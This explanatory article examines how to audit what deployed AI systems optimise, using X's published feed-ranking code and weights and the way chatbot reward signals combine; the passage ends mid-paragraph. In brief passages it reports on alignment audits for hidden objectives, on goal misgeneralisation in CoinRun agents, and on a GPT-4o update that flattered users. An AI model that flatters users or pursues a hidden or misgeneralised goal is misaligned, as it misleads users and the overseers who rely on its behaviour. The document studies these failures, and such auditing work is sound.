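# Auditing what a deployed AI model optimises: what training configurations and runtime traces show and what they miss

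## What it means for a deployed model to have an objective

In machine learning, an objective function is the quantity that a training process or a running system is set up to maximise or minimise. For a spam filter, it might be the number of emails it misfiles. Engineers choose the quantity, use a computer to adjust the system until the quantity stops improving, and then deploy the system. In a large consumer product, different teams optimise different quantities at different stages, and people call each of them "the objective".

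What a product optimises matters to people outside the company that runs it. A feed that favours posts likely to draw replies will look different from one that favours posts readers are later glad to have seen, but neither a reader nor a regulator can easily tell from the screen which one they are looking at. Researchers who study language models use the term "alignment audit" for an investigation into whether a model that seems well behaved is pursuing a hidden objective. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) traces the term to Marks and colleagues. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) call the objectives that language models implicitly optimise "dangerously opaque". An objective can be hidden because someone concealed it or because nobody at the company noticed it.

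### Training, rewards and ranking

Recommenders and chatbots both use neural networks. A neural network computes an output from an input through many steps of arithmetic. The output also depends on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large language model has billions of them. Training is the search for parameter values that do well on the objective.

In supervised training, people supply examples with the right answers. The network produces its own answer, a formula called the loss measures how far off it is, and an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Language models are first trained this way on ordinary text, where the right answer is the next word. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a primer from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes next-word prediction as a powerful but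 far from perfect proxy for giving a sensible response to any prompt.

Reinforcement learning can train a model using only scores for its responses, without correct answers to copy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses from humans or existing models. It then gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them using a set of reward signals, and updates the parameters to make higher-rated responses more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. A signal often comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained to imitate people's judgements. According to OpenAI, both the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's final behaviour.

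A recommender chooses which posts, videos or products to show a person, and in what order. Most major platforms do this by predicting what the person would do with each candidate. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained the arithmetic for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, after Twitter (now X) had published its formula. Learned models estimate the probability of each kind of action, the system multiplies each probability by a ranking weight, and the sum is the post's score:

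score = Σ (ranking weight of action *i* × predicted probability of action *i*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has ranking weight 1 and a reply 10. Post A has a 20% chance of a like from a given reader and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. Post B, with chances of 5% and 4%, scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 and ranks first. If the weight of a reply is cut to 2, A ranks first, with 0.22 to B's 0.13, even though the network and its predictions are unchanged.

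"Weights" can mean either ranking weights, which are a few dozen numbers that people pick, or the parameters of a neural network, which are numbers that training produces. In 2023 Twitter published its ranking weights but withheld its trained models, so the claim that it "released the weights" would have been true only in the first sense.

X's policy page *Our approach to recommendations* is similarly ambiguous. It says that no signal is "statically assigned a greater weight of importance over another". This may well be true if signals are inputs, such as the accounts a person follows, because the network determines how much each one matters case by case. But it does not fit the predicted actions in the 2023 formula, some of which had much larger ranking weights than others.

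### Five quantities under one name

CSET's primer distinguishes the task a designer has in mind, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. A deployed product needs finer distinctions, because a scoring formula and a launch decision can come between the trained model and the public. The five things to distinguish are the stated purpose, the training objective, the scoring formula, the launch metric and the learned goal. X's For You feed and ChatGPT show where companies record each of these, if they record it at all.

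The stated purpose is what the company says the product is for. X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations* says the aim is to deliver "the best of what's happening in the world right now". In a January 2025 post quoted by Social Media Today, X's owner, Elon Musk, said the goal was to maximise "unregretted user-seconds" and that negative content was increasing user time but not unregretted user time. "Unregretted user-seconds" sounds like a quantity, but the post gave no way of measuring regret. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company does not aim to hold people's attention and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly and treats returning as evidence of usefulness, but this count does not distinguish people who return out of habit from people who return out of need.

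The training objective is the loss or reward that the training run optimised. X says that its network trains continuously on likes, reposts and replies. Such a network normally learns to predict these responses, not to increase them. Its loss is low when its predictions are accurate, including when it correctly predicts that a post will get no replies. The push towards replies comes from the weight they are given in ranking. When a chatbot is trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward acts directly on what the model writes. Both kinds of objective are written out exactly in the company's training configuration. OpenAI has described the kinds of signal it uses for ChatGPT, but has not published a full list or the weighting.

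The scoring formula ranks the options while the product runs. On X, it is a weighted sum that is then adjusted. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's published code backwards from the timeline and found 15 predicted actions feeding the sum, followed by factors that multiply the result. With the default settings, a reply from an account the reader does not follow keeps 0.5625 of its score, because it is multiplied by 0.75 for being a reply and by 0.75 again for coming from outside the reader's network. The published code contains the formula's structure but not most of its numbers. Narayanan noted in 2023 that Twitter kept its ranking weights apart from the code because it needed to change them often. In the later release that Bekavac and Mayer examined, all 30 ranking weights default to 0.0. X sets the real values at runtime, and they can differ between experiment groups, so two people who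 open the app at the same moment may get feeds that maximise different things.

A chatbot normally has no such sum. It generates its answer piece by piece, using probabilities computed from its parameters. Much of what people set at this stage is text, such as the system prompt, a standing instruction that the company puts before a conversation.

Before releasing a new version to everyone, companies commonly run an A/B test, in which different groups of users get different versions at the same time. The launch metric is whatever number decides which version stays. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. In April 2025 these measures favoured an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update, found that it flattered users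 and validated their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it within days. A launch metric changes no parameters by itself, but it still works as an objective because a company that repeatedly keeps the version with the better numbers is in effect searching for whatever raises them. X's code refers to experiment groups, but the release that Bekavac and Mayer studied leaves out the experiment configurations, so outsiders cannot learn from it which metrics decide whether X keeps a version.

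### The goal a model ends up with

The learned goal is what the trained model actually pursues, so far as it pursues anything. No company can write it down in advance. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right.

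An auditor with the reward settings for that run would have found a correctly recorded reward for coins and nothing about going right. The problem came from the training levels. When just 2% of them had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin much more reliably. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, so the reward fitted "yellow" and "line" equally well. When they then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

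Langosco and colleagues call the training reward *R* the intended objective, and the different reward *R′* that the agent appears to optimise the behavioural objective. They say that goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and, on average, its path τ satisfies

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Here p_agent is the probability of that path averaged over many possible goal-seeking agents, and p_device is the same average over fixed rules of behaviour that optimise nothing. The inequality separates an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that fails without pursuing any goal. Whether an agent learns the wrong goal also depends on the training method. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents in simple grid worlds learned the wrong goal under a standard method that maximises average reward. Methods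 that try to minimise the agent's largest shortfall from the best achievable score were less prone to this failure, though they did not always find the policy that minimises that shortfall.

How far this carries over to large models is in dispute. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes a model's patterns of computation and need not become the model's own goal. Others expect powerful systems to pursue reward for its own sake, or to have some almost arbitrary long-term goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that a model with any of these motivations would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. These are arguments, not measurements, but CoinRun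 is a small working example of this divergence between training and deployment. It suggests that an auditor cannot identify a model's goal from high training scores alone.

It is something of a stretch to say that a recommender has a learned goal, since its network only predicts. It is more useful to ask what the network, the formula and users' reactions together end up promoting. A study presented in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest, which no help page gives as the aim.

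### The records an auditor may get

An auditor works from records, and each type of record bears on some of the five objectives and is nearly silent on others.

| Record | What it holds | What it can bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Public documentation | Help pages, policies, technical reports, published code | The stated purpose; anything else only as far as the company chooses to describe it |
| Training configuration | Data, loss, reward signals and their weights, starting checkpoint, code version | The training objective; also clues to the learned goal, if the data are included |
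| Runtime configuration | Ranking weights, system prompts, feature switches, routing rules | The scoring formula, or its nearest equivalent in a chatbot |
| Runtime traces | Inputs, intermediate scores, settings in force and output for single decisions | Whether the scoring formula on file is the one in use; indirect evidence of the learned goal |
| Checkpoints | The model's parameters as saved at one moment in training | The learned goal, through tests and inspection |

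The launch metric belongs in experiment reports and the notes of whoever approved the release, rather than in this table, so an auditor has to ask for those documents separately. Outsiders know how OpenAI weighed the evidence in April 2025 because OpenAI published an account after the update went wrong.

A configuration file gives the settings that should apply, whereas a good trace shows which settings applied to a particular decision. Traces cover only the situations that arose, but an auditor with a checkpoint can test the model in new ones, much as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin.

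### Accuracy and completeness

If a company gives an auditor a supposedly complete list of its product's objectives, the auditor has to check whether the product actually optimises each one and whether any are missing.

A claim about what a deployed model optimises can be wrong even when it is based on genuine code. Bekavac and Mayer found that the code in X's 2023 releases multiplied the scores of authors with the blue badge by 4 for readers who followed them and by 2 for other readers. By the 2025 release, those boosts had either been removed or remained in code that no longer runs, so anyone who reported the leftover code as current policy would be wrong.

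A record of what a system optimises can be incomplete even when every entry is correct. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reported that Twitter had boosted Musk's own tweets by a factor of 1,000. A table of ranking weights for likes, replies and reposts could have been accurate at the time and still have missed the main reason those tweets came first. An accurate entry can also omit some of what the listed signal rewards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality that also favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures, a habit that spread to answers outside that personality. An entry reading "Nerdy personality reward" would have been accurate, but few people would have predicted the goblin metaphors from it.

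An auditor can establish accuracy by checking every entry on the list. Completeness is harder to establish, because no number of correct entries can prove that nothing is missing. The auditor therefore also has to look for product behaviour that the listed objectives don't explain, and a single unexplained boost is enough to show that the list is incomplete.

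## What X's published ranking code shows and leaves out

X has published more of the code that ranks its feed than any other large social network, so its releases are the fullest public test of working out what a model optimises from its configuration. The ranking weights were public in 2023, blank in 2025, withheld in early 2026 and public again from August 2026, so outsiders can compare what they learn from the code with and without the weights.

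### The releases from 2023 to 2026

Twitter published its first code on 31 March 2023. Musk said that anyone interested could now determine "with reasonable accuracy" what the service would probably show users. The ranking weights were in a README, an explanatory text file, in a companion repository. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75.

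Almost as soon as X published the code, some users mistook a set of search scoring parameters for the rules of the timeline, and the researcher Sol Messing pointed out the error. Messing's analysis, CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, adds that some of the search code had once served the timeline too, so the mistake was easy to make.

The next major release came in September 2025 as a single change that added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195. The code gives each of the 30 ranking weights a default of 0.0 and upper and lower limits, which Bekavac and Mayer list in an appendix. The weight for reporting a post must lie between −20,000 and 0, two others must lie between −1,000 and 0, and five that concern time spent on a post must lie between 0 and 1,000. The remaining 22 can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000. An outsider can therefore tell from the limits whether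 X rewards or penalises the behaviour for eight of the weights, but not for the other 22.

In January 2026 X moved to a new repository. Musk had promised on 10 January to publish the new algorithm within seven days and to repeat the exercise every four weeks with notes for developers, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The code appeared on 20 January. X's README describes a ranker built on a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, which X adapted from the Grok-1 model of Musk's AI company xAI. X left out the ranking weights "for security reasons", as Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported. (Engadget's account of what had gone missing has a slip in it. It makes a reply in 2023 worth 27 retweets, but by the listed weights a reply was worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets.)

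An update on 15 May added what X's notes call a runnable end-to-end inference pipeline, which is code that turns a request into a ranked feed. It did not include the weights, which X published on 13 August 2026 in a file called param.rs. The marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026) copied them into a table in *X published the real rules of reach*. Other readings match this table where they overlap. Li and Gao report the same cut in the reply weight, from 13.5 to 5.0, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the same 40 to 1 ratio between copying a post's link and liking it.

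X has changed some of the numbers since. The only detailed account of the changes is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude. It lists several values as of early December 2026. A dash in the table below marks a value not given in these works.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
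| Repost | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5.0 | – |
| Reply, when reader and author follow each other | – | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 | 20 |
| Sharing by direct message | – | 5.0 | 5 |
| Clicking | – | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | – | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | – | −234 | −234 |

### How two numbers change the order of a feed

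A small example shows what depends on these values. Suppose that a reader has a 0.20 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of replying to it. For post B the chances are 0.04 and 0.02. Counting only likes and replies, and ignoring the later adjustments, the scores are:

| Weights | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: like 0.5, reply 13.5 | 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235 | 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29 | B |
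| 2025 code defaults: both 0.0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| August 2026: like 0.5, reply 5.0 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 | A |

A's advantage in likes is 0.16 and B's advantage in replies is 0.01, so B comes first only if a reply weighs more than 16 times as much as a like. The ratio was 27 in 2023, which puts B first, and 10 in August 2026, which puts A first. Someone who had all the 2025 code but not the production values of the weights would know that a weighted sum determines the order, but not which post comes first.

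The August file also adds 15 points for a reply between people who follow each other. If the reader and B's author follow each other, but the reader and A's author do not, B scores 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42 and ranks first again. A headline figure such as "a reply is worth 5" can therefore be accurate but still produce the wrong order for the accounts a person knows best.

The weights multiply predictions, not counts of past actions, which Foreground Digital found most of the popular summaries in August had overlooked. According to a comment above the weights in X's file, each number reflects both how much X values an action and how often the action happens. Copying a link has a high weight partly because hardly anyone does it. To use invented but plausible chances, if a reader has a 4% chance of liking a post and a 0.05% chance of copying its link, the post gets 0.02 points from the like and 0.01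 from the link. The like contributes twice as much, although its weight is one fortieth as large. A one in 10,000 chance that the reader reports the post takes away 0.0234 points, which is more than the like adds.

A table of weights alone doesn't show which behaviour the feed mostly rewards, because that also depends on the typical size of each prediction, which X has not published. The 2023 ranker already worked from predicted probabilities, as Li and Gao describe, and in 2026 X replaced the model that makes the predictions. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, was therefore wrong about the old system when he told Engadget that it scored posts by real numbers of likes and shares and that the new one uses predictions.

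The shape of the formula can matter more than the numbers in it, and the shape has been public throughout. Li and Gao point out that a weighted sum lets any action stand in for any other at a fixed rate, which for likes and replies is

rate = ranking weight of a like ÷ ranking weight of a reply

In X's 2023 ranking code, a rise of one percentage point in the predicted probability of a like made up for a fall of 0.037 points in that of a reply. By August 2026, it made up for a fall of 0.1 points. Li and Gao argue that letting likes make up for replies helps posts from unreliable sources, because quick reactions are a larger share of the engagement with those posts. In their data on the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0% of that engagement on average, compared with 46.4% for posts from credible sources with the same total engagement. They also tested other ranking rules in a simulation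 of the 2023 algorithm. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between the two kinds of source, and sometimes widened it. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes narrowed the gap without reducing engagement.

The result comes from a simulation that uses the weights X published in 2023, the latest available at the time, to approximate a feed people saw in 2024. It still suggests that an auditor should not treat the weights as the whole objective. Even the 2025 release, in which every weight was zero, showed that X adds its predictions together and does not require any one of them.

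### Following the 2025 code back from the timeline

The most careful audit of X's code, by Bekavac and Mayer, covers the 2025 repository, not the one X opened in January 2026. The 2025 release has about 615,000 lines, mostly Scala and Java, spread over dozens of services. Reading it all in order would be impractical and would still miss whatever X sets outside the code. Bekavac and Mayer therefore started with the finished timeline and worked back through the steps that produced it, a procedure they call a backwards walk.

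They first listed the parts that X itself describes as live or recently changed, using its help pages and staff posts only to decide where to look. They then started at the code that assembles the For You timeline and followed the connections to each part on the list, setting aside any part that the pipeline X actually serves never calls. For the remaining parts, they traced each input back to whatever produces it and recorded a dead end wherever the trail left the repository.

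One of their examples is a reply by an author with the paid blue badge, scored for a reader who does not follow that author. A service that merges about 35 sources finds the reply. Fixed rules discard it if it is more than 48 hours old or the reader has already seen it. Other services attach information, including the author's badge and, if X has switched them on, annotations by the language model Grok. An external model called Navi then makes the predictions, which the system combines in a weighted sum and adjusts. If X has enabled them, four filters remove posts that Grok has marked as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the system places the reply among advertisements and about twenty other modules. Outsiders can read the exact age limit in the published code, but they cannot see the Navi model.

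Bekavac and Mayer sort the components into four classes by how much an outsider can inspect. The table lists their 13 dead ends with the class of each.

| Class | What the release contains | Example | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that scales an account's reputation to 0–100 | None |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, without the production values | The factor that lowers posts from accounts the reader does not follow, 0.75 by default | Values of the 30 ranking weights; on/off switches for Grok and other parts; job settings and data behind the reputation score |
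| III, interface only | The call to an outside service or model | The component that attaches Grok's annotations | The Navi model; a second ranking model, Phoenix; interest-similarity scores; the producer of Grok's annotations; the identifiers of Grok's topics; the index of "evergreen" videos |
| IV, opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts | That table; the definitions of Grok's labels; the source of the gold, grey and legacy badges; the video product behind a carousel in the feed |

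Ten of the 13 dead ends fall into the two least inspectable classes. Full inspectability can also be worth less than it sounds. The reputation score starts from PageRank, a measure of an account's standing in the network of who follows whom, and the code scales the raw value *r* as

reputation = round(130 + 5.21 × ln *r*), kept between 0 and 100

An account with *r* = 0.001 gets a score of 94, before any penalty for following many more people than follow it back. Anyone can repeat that calculation, but in the 2025 pipeline the score affects the timeline only as one input to the ranking model, and how much it changes the model's output is unknown.

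The paid badge raises a similar but more political problem. The fixed boosts of 2023 are gone, but the badge is still an input to Navi, so it could raise or lower a post's score by an amount that nobody outside X can see. Bekavac and Mayer say that comparing scores for matched posts with the badge switched on and off would settle the question. The code also gives "evergreen" posts extra routes into the pool of candidates, although the routes added in 2025 are off by default. Nothing in the release explains who or what selects these posts.

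The reachability check kept a set of false findings out of the audit. The 2025 update rebuilt the For You feed around one main pipeline but left three older ones in the repository. Their files refer to 36 parameters that the release does not define, so they look like dead ends. All 36 appear, with names and defaults, in the July 2023 code. They include the old ranker's 17 engagement weights and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. In 2023 Messing noted that Twitter appeared to remove competitors' links, which was a reasonable reading at the time. In the 2025 files the same filters are leftovers, and Bekavac and Mayer say they would have reported such leftovers as live without the check.

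Grok can label a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is used only for metrics and does not affect recommendations. The released code supports this, since no filter, model input or score adjustment uses the label. But if X turns on a logging switch that is off by default, the system records how many left, right and neutral posts it served in each request, together with the reader's user ID. Services outside the release could read those records, and what unpublished code does with the label is unknown.

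All of this describes released code, not a running service. The reachability check follows the pipelines X registers in the repository, which may differ from those it deploys, and Bekavac and Mayer do not say which switches are on or how often any mechanism fires. They did not analyse the 2026 repository, which contains X's rewritten code, because they had already begun when it appeared and X's help pages still referred to the older one.

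### What August 2026 settled

In Bekavac and Mayer's scheme, publishing a parameter's production values moves it from class II to class I. X did this for the ranking weights in its August release. The weights show which kinds of engagement the system rewards, at least for the day X copied out the file. This was one of the questions Bekavac and Mayer's audit had to leave open.

X said it hoped the release would let people judge "whether the system is fair, and why they see particular content" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that outsiders could run some of the systems, such as the ranker, and that X would consider code they submitted. The published codebase grew roughly 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering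 Algorithms*.

X also began to offer some users a file listing labels on their account or posts that might limit visibility. In September it added notices telling users when local law has reduced a post's reach (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*). The file and notices are a small but welcome piece of runtime trace. They show labels but not scores, so nobody can use them to work out why one post ranked above another.

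Outside researchers had said what they wanted six months earlier, when they reviewed the January code for Engadget. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called that release "redacted" and said it gave a pretence of transparency, because people would think they could use it for auditing or oversight when they could not. Lazzaroni complained that the release included the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever else its designers do.

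The August release met these requests only in part. It includes the weights but only a small model, and the training data remain closed. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, based on a reading of the repository on 14 August, describes a "mini" version of the Phoenix ranker of about three gigabytes. It quotes no size for the larger production version because X's documentation gives none. The absence of the production model matters more than it would have in 2023 because, by X's account, the new system has dropped every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules, so nearly everything that used to be readable as a rule is now inside the model. Researchers can use the small version to see how the components fit together, but not to find out what the production ranker predicts for a given reader and post.

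X also withheld the prompts that instruct its classifiers. Onyx Digital Intelligence traced one case, the detection of coordinated spam in replies. A language model flags suspected spam, and fixed checks discard the doubtful cases. The system then sets the ranking score of each remaining reply to 0.0, regardless of the ranking weights, and adds a label that can limit the reply's visibility. The code shows that the system exempts accounts with a high internal reputation, accounts with the grey badge that X gives to governments and multilateral bodies, and replies under posts by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers. What counts as spam depends on the prompt, and according to a note in the code, X excluded the prompt templates to make the system harder to game.

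Publishing moderation rules in full would help coordinated accounts evade them, as Bekavac and Mayer accept, but they add that outsiders cannot judge whether any particular omission is justified. X's record on the weights gives some reason to doubt its security claims. It withheld the weights in January, citing security, then published them less than seven months later and has continued to publish new values. Prompts may well be more sensitive than weights, but merely citing security does not show that they are.

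The August table has one number for each weight, whereas the 2025 code let the values vary by experiment group. That code also had an optional setting, off by default, which multiplied the weights by a random factor that varied by user and day. If X still works this way, the file gives one version of the objective, and readers can't tell whether their own feed used it.

### Snapshots of a system that keeps changing

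Published ranking code goes out of date quickly. Twitter had already updated its file of weights once by the time Narayanan wrote *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Musk said in March 2023 that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the old repository received only two substantive updates after its launch, in July 2023 and September 2025. Updates every 48 hours would have meant nearly 400 between those two dates. The newer repository has had gaps too. In July 2026, between the May and August releases, X decided to give more prominence to replies from people a user already follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*).

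If Mick is right, the public record has followed production more closely since August. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. The first two increases were exactly 10% each and the last was almost exactly 5%. Such round percentages look more like tuning by hand than a fresh estimate from data, though Mick reports no explanation from X.

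Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so a change in one weight means little until the reader has checked the others. Over the same months, the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. A "not interested" cancelled 86.4 equally probable likes in August and 78.7 in December, so the penalty shrank relative to likes even though the number in the file grew. It grew relative to copied links, whose weight stayed at 20.

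The same December release leaves out a setting that determines whether X applies one of its stated ranking rules. X labels posts that fish for replies and says it does not count predicted replies to them when ranking. If so, Post B in the example above would keep only its points for likes. Mick found nearly every part of this mechanism switched on, but the public code omits the last switch, which is inside the ranker. Mick thinks it is probably on, because X would be unlikely to look up labels for 200 posts per feed and then ignore them. That reasoning is sensible but still a guess, which X could settle by disclosing the setting.

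According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk announced on 15 July 2026 that X would open its entire codebase without exception after a security review, and would invite third parties to check that the running system matched the published code. The August release left out the prompts, though X may not have meant it as the final release. Onyx Digital Intelligence wrote in August that nobody outside X could confirm the match without the production model. Neither that account nor Mick's in December reports that X has given an outside reviewer access.

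Readers on Slashdot raised the same doubt when the August code came out. One expected the codebase to be genuine but not the "levers" that staff can pull on a live system. Technical methods can prove which code a machine is running, but to test this suspicion, a reviewer would also need the values in use on a given day for every experiment group, to compare with the public file.

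## Why a list of reward signals does not reveal what a language model is trained towards

When X published its ranking weights, anyone could see how much a predicted reply counts relative to a predicted like, because the weights all multiply probabilities between 0 and 1. Readers would learn much less from an equally exact table of a chatbot's reward signals, because reward signals have no common scale and many come from neural networks whose scoring criteria nobody wrote down.

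### How training combines the signals

The usual way to train on several reward signals is to add them up. For each response, the total is

R = Σ (*w*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ) − λ × drift

Here *r*ᵢ is the score from signal *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. Drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their values at the start of training, and λ sets how strongly that movement is penalised.

The penalty makes the starting model part of the objective. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard solution, in which the ideal trained model's probability for each response is the starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 1% of the time and answer B 99% of the time, and A's weighted reward is 2 points higher. With the same list of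 reward signals and weights, the trained model gives answer A about 7% of the time if the penalty strength λ is 1, and about 36% of the time if λ is 0.5.

### Why the listed weights mislead

Training depends on how rewards differ between responses. In one widely used method, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the training code subtracts the group's average reward from each response's total reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the above-average responses more likely. A signal that gives every response 0.9 cancels out, whatever its weight, so a signal's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores.

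Suppose a configuration lists two signals, the first with five times the weight of the second:

| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed weight | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Spread of scores | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Weight × spread | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Share of the variance in total reward | 20% | 80% |
| Share if the code first rescales each signal to a spread of 1 | 96% | 4% |

If the signals are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Signal 2 contributes 0.04 of that, so ranking the two signals by weight alone would put them in the wrong order.

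The problem is worse if the signals conflict. If their correlation is ρ, the covariance of the total reward with signal 1 is 0.01 + 0.02ρ. At ρ = −0.5 this is zero, so a response's total reward has no linear relation to its score on signal 1. Below −0.5, responses that score higher on signal 1 tend to get less total reward, and training pushes on average against signal 1, even though it has the largest weight on the list.

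The last row of the table depends on whether the code rescales the rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that multiplying a reward by *c* multiplies its variance by *c*², and that developers commonly rescale rewards for this reason. The same two lines of configuration can therefore give signal 1 a fifth of the variance or nearly all of it. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) reports that in a text-to-speech system, the reward with the larger spread had more influence on training, and that dividing each reward by its spread gave the developers more precise control.

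The spread also varies. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses a signal's share as its weight times its spread, divided by the sum of those products for all signals, which gives signal 2 two thirds in the example. The spread is calculated separately for each group of responses, so the shares differ from prompt to prompt and change as the model improves. A reward for correct formatting, for instance, has no spread once every response is correctly formatted, so it stops affecting the model even though its weight is still in the file.

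Changing a reward's weight doesn't always change a model's behaviour much, even when the rewards are rescaled. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model with one reward for correct answers to maths problems and another for keeping answers under 4,000 tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Before training, 85.6% of its answers to problems from AIME, a hard maths competition, ran over the limit. After training with equal weights and the standard method, only 2.1% did. Cutting the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 moved that figure by less than half a percentage point, whether or not each reward was rescaled first. The figure rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. The smaller cuts had little effect because the length reward was much easier to earn, so the model learned to earn it first.

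Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only when the answer was also correct. Under the standard method, 29.2% of AIME answers now exceeded the length limit. In Li and Gao's simulation of X's feed, requiring enough predicted replies also achieved what reweighting could not. An auditor needs the code that combines the signals as well as the numbers that go into it.

Jiang and colleagues showed how much that code can matter by training a small open model, again with rewards for accuracy and length. The model's average accuracy on five sets of maths problems was 25.8% before this training and between 13.4% and 42.2% after it, depending on which of four methods combined the rewards. With the worst method, the model kept almost 98% of its answers within the length limit but got most of them wrong.

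Giving a signal more weight can coincide with a lower score on it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on training a language model to turn written descriptions into process models, with separate rewards for different aspects of quality. The syntax score was 0.662 when syntax had 60% of the weight and 0.926 without that emphasis. Someone who had only the weights would have predicted the opposite. The suggested explanation, that uneven weights left less information in the combined reward, is plausible but untested.

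### What a reward model's name leaves out

An auditor could have the code and each signal's weight and spread, and still not know what the signals reward. For example, a configuration may list a "helpfulness reward model, weight 0.7". That name describes what the developers wanted the reward model to learn, but what it actually learned depends on its training data and the model it was built from.

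*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a public ranking. All five had a length bias, but it differed between models. An older model favoured long answers. Developers had trained several newer ones on data curated to remove that preference, but the correction went too far, and these models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Hedging also lowered scores. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average. None of this would appear in a configuration file, and the length results suggest that even a note written in good faith, saying "corrected for length bias", could mislead.

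A reward model's scores also depend on the language model it was built from. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. Among one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The difference was already present in the base models. A configuration that names the preference data but not the base model therefore omits something that affects the values a chatbot learns.

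Meta has published an unusually complete example. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe training versions of the Meta AI chatbot partly on the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, that users can attach to a response. Only about 0.1% of responses get one. The team trained a reward model to predict these reactions and used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety:

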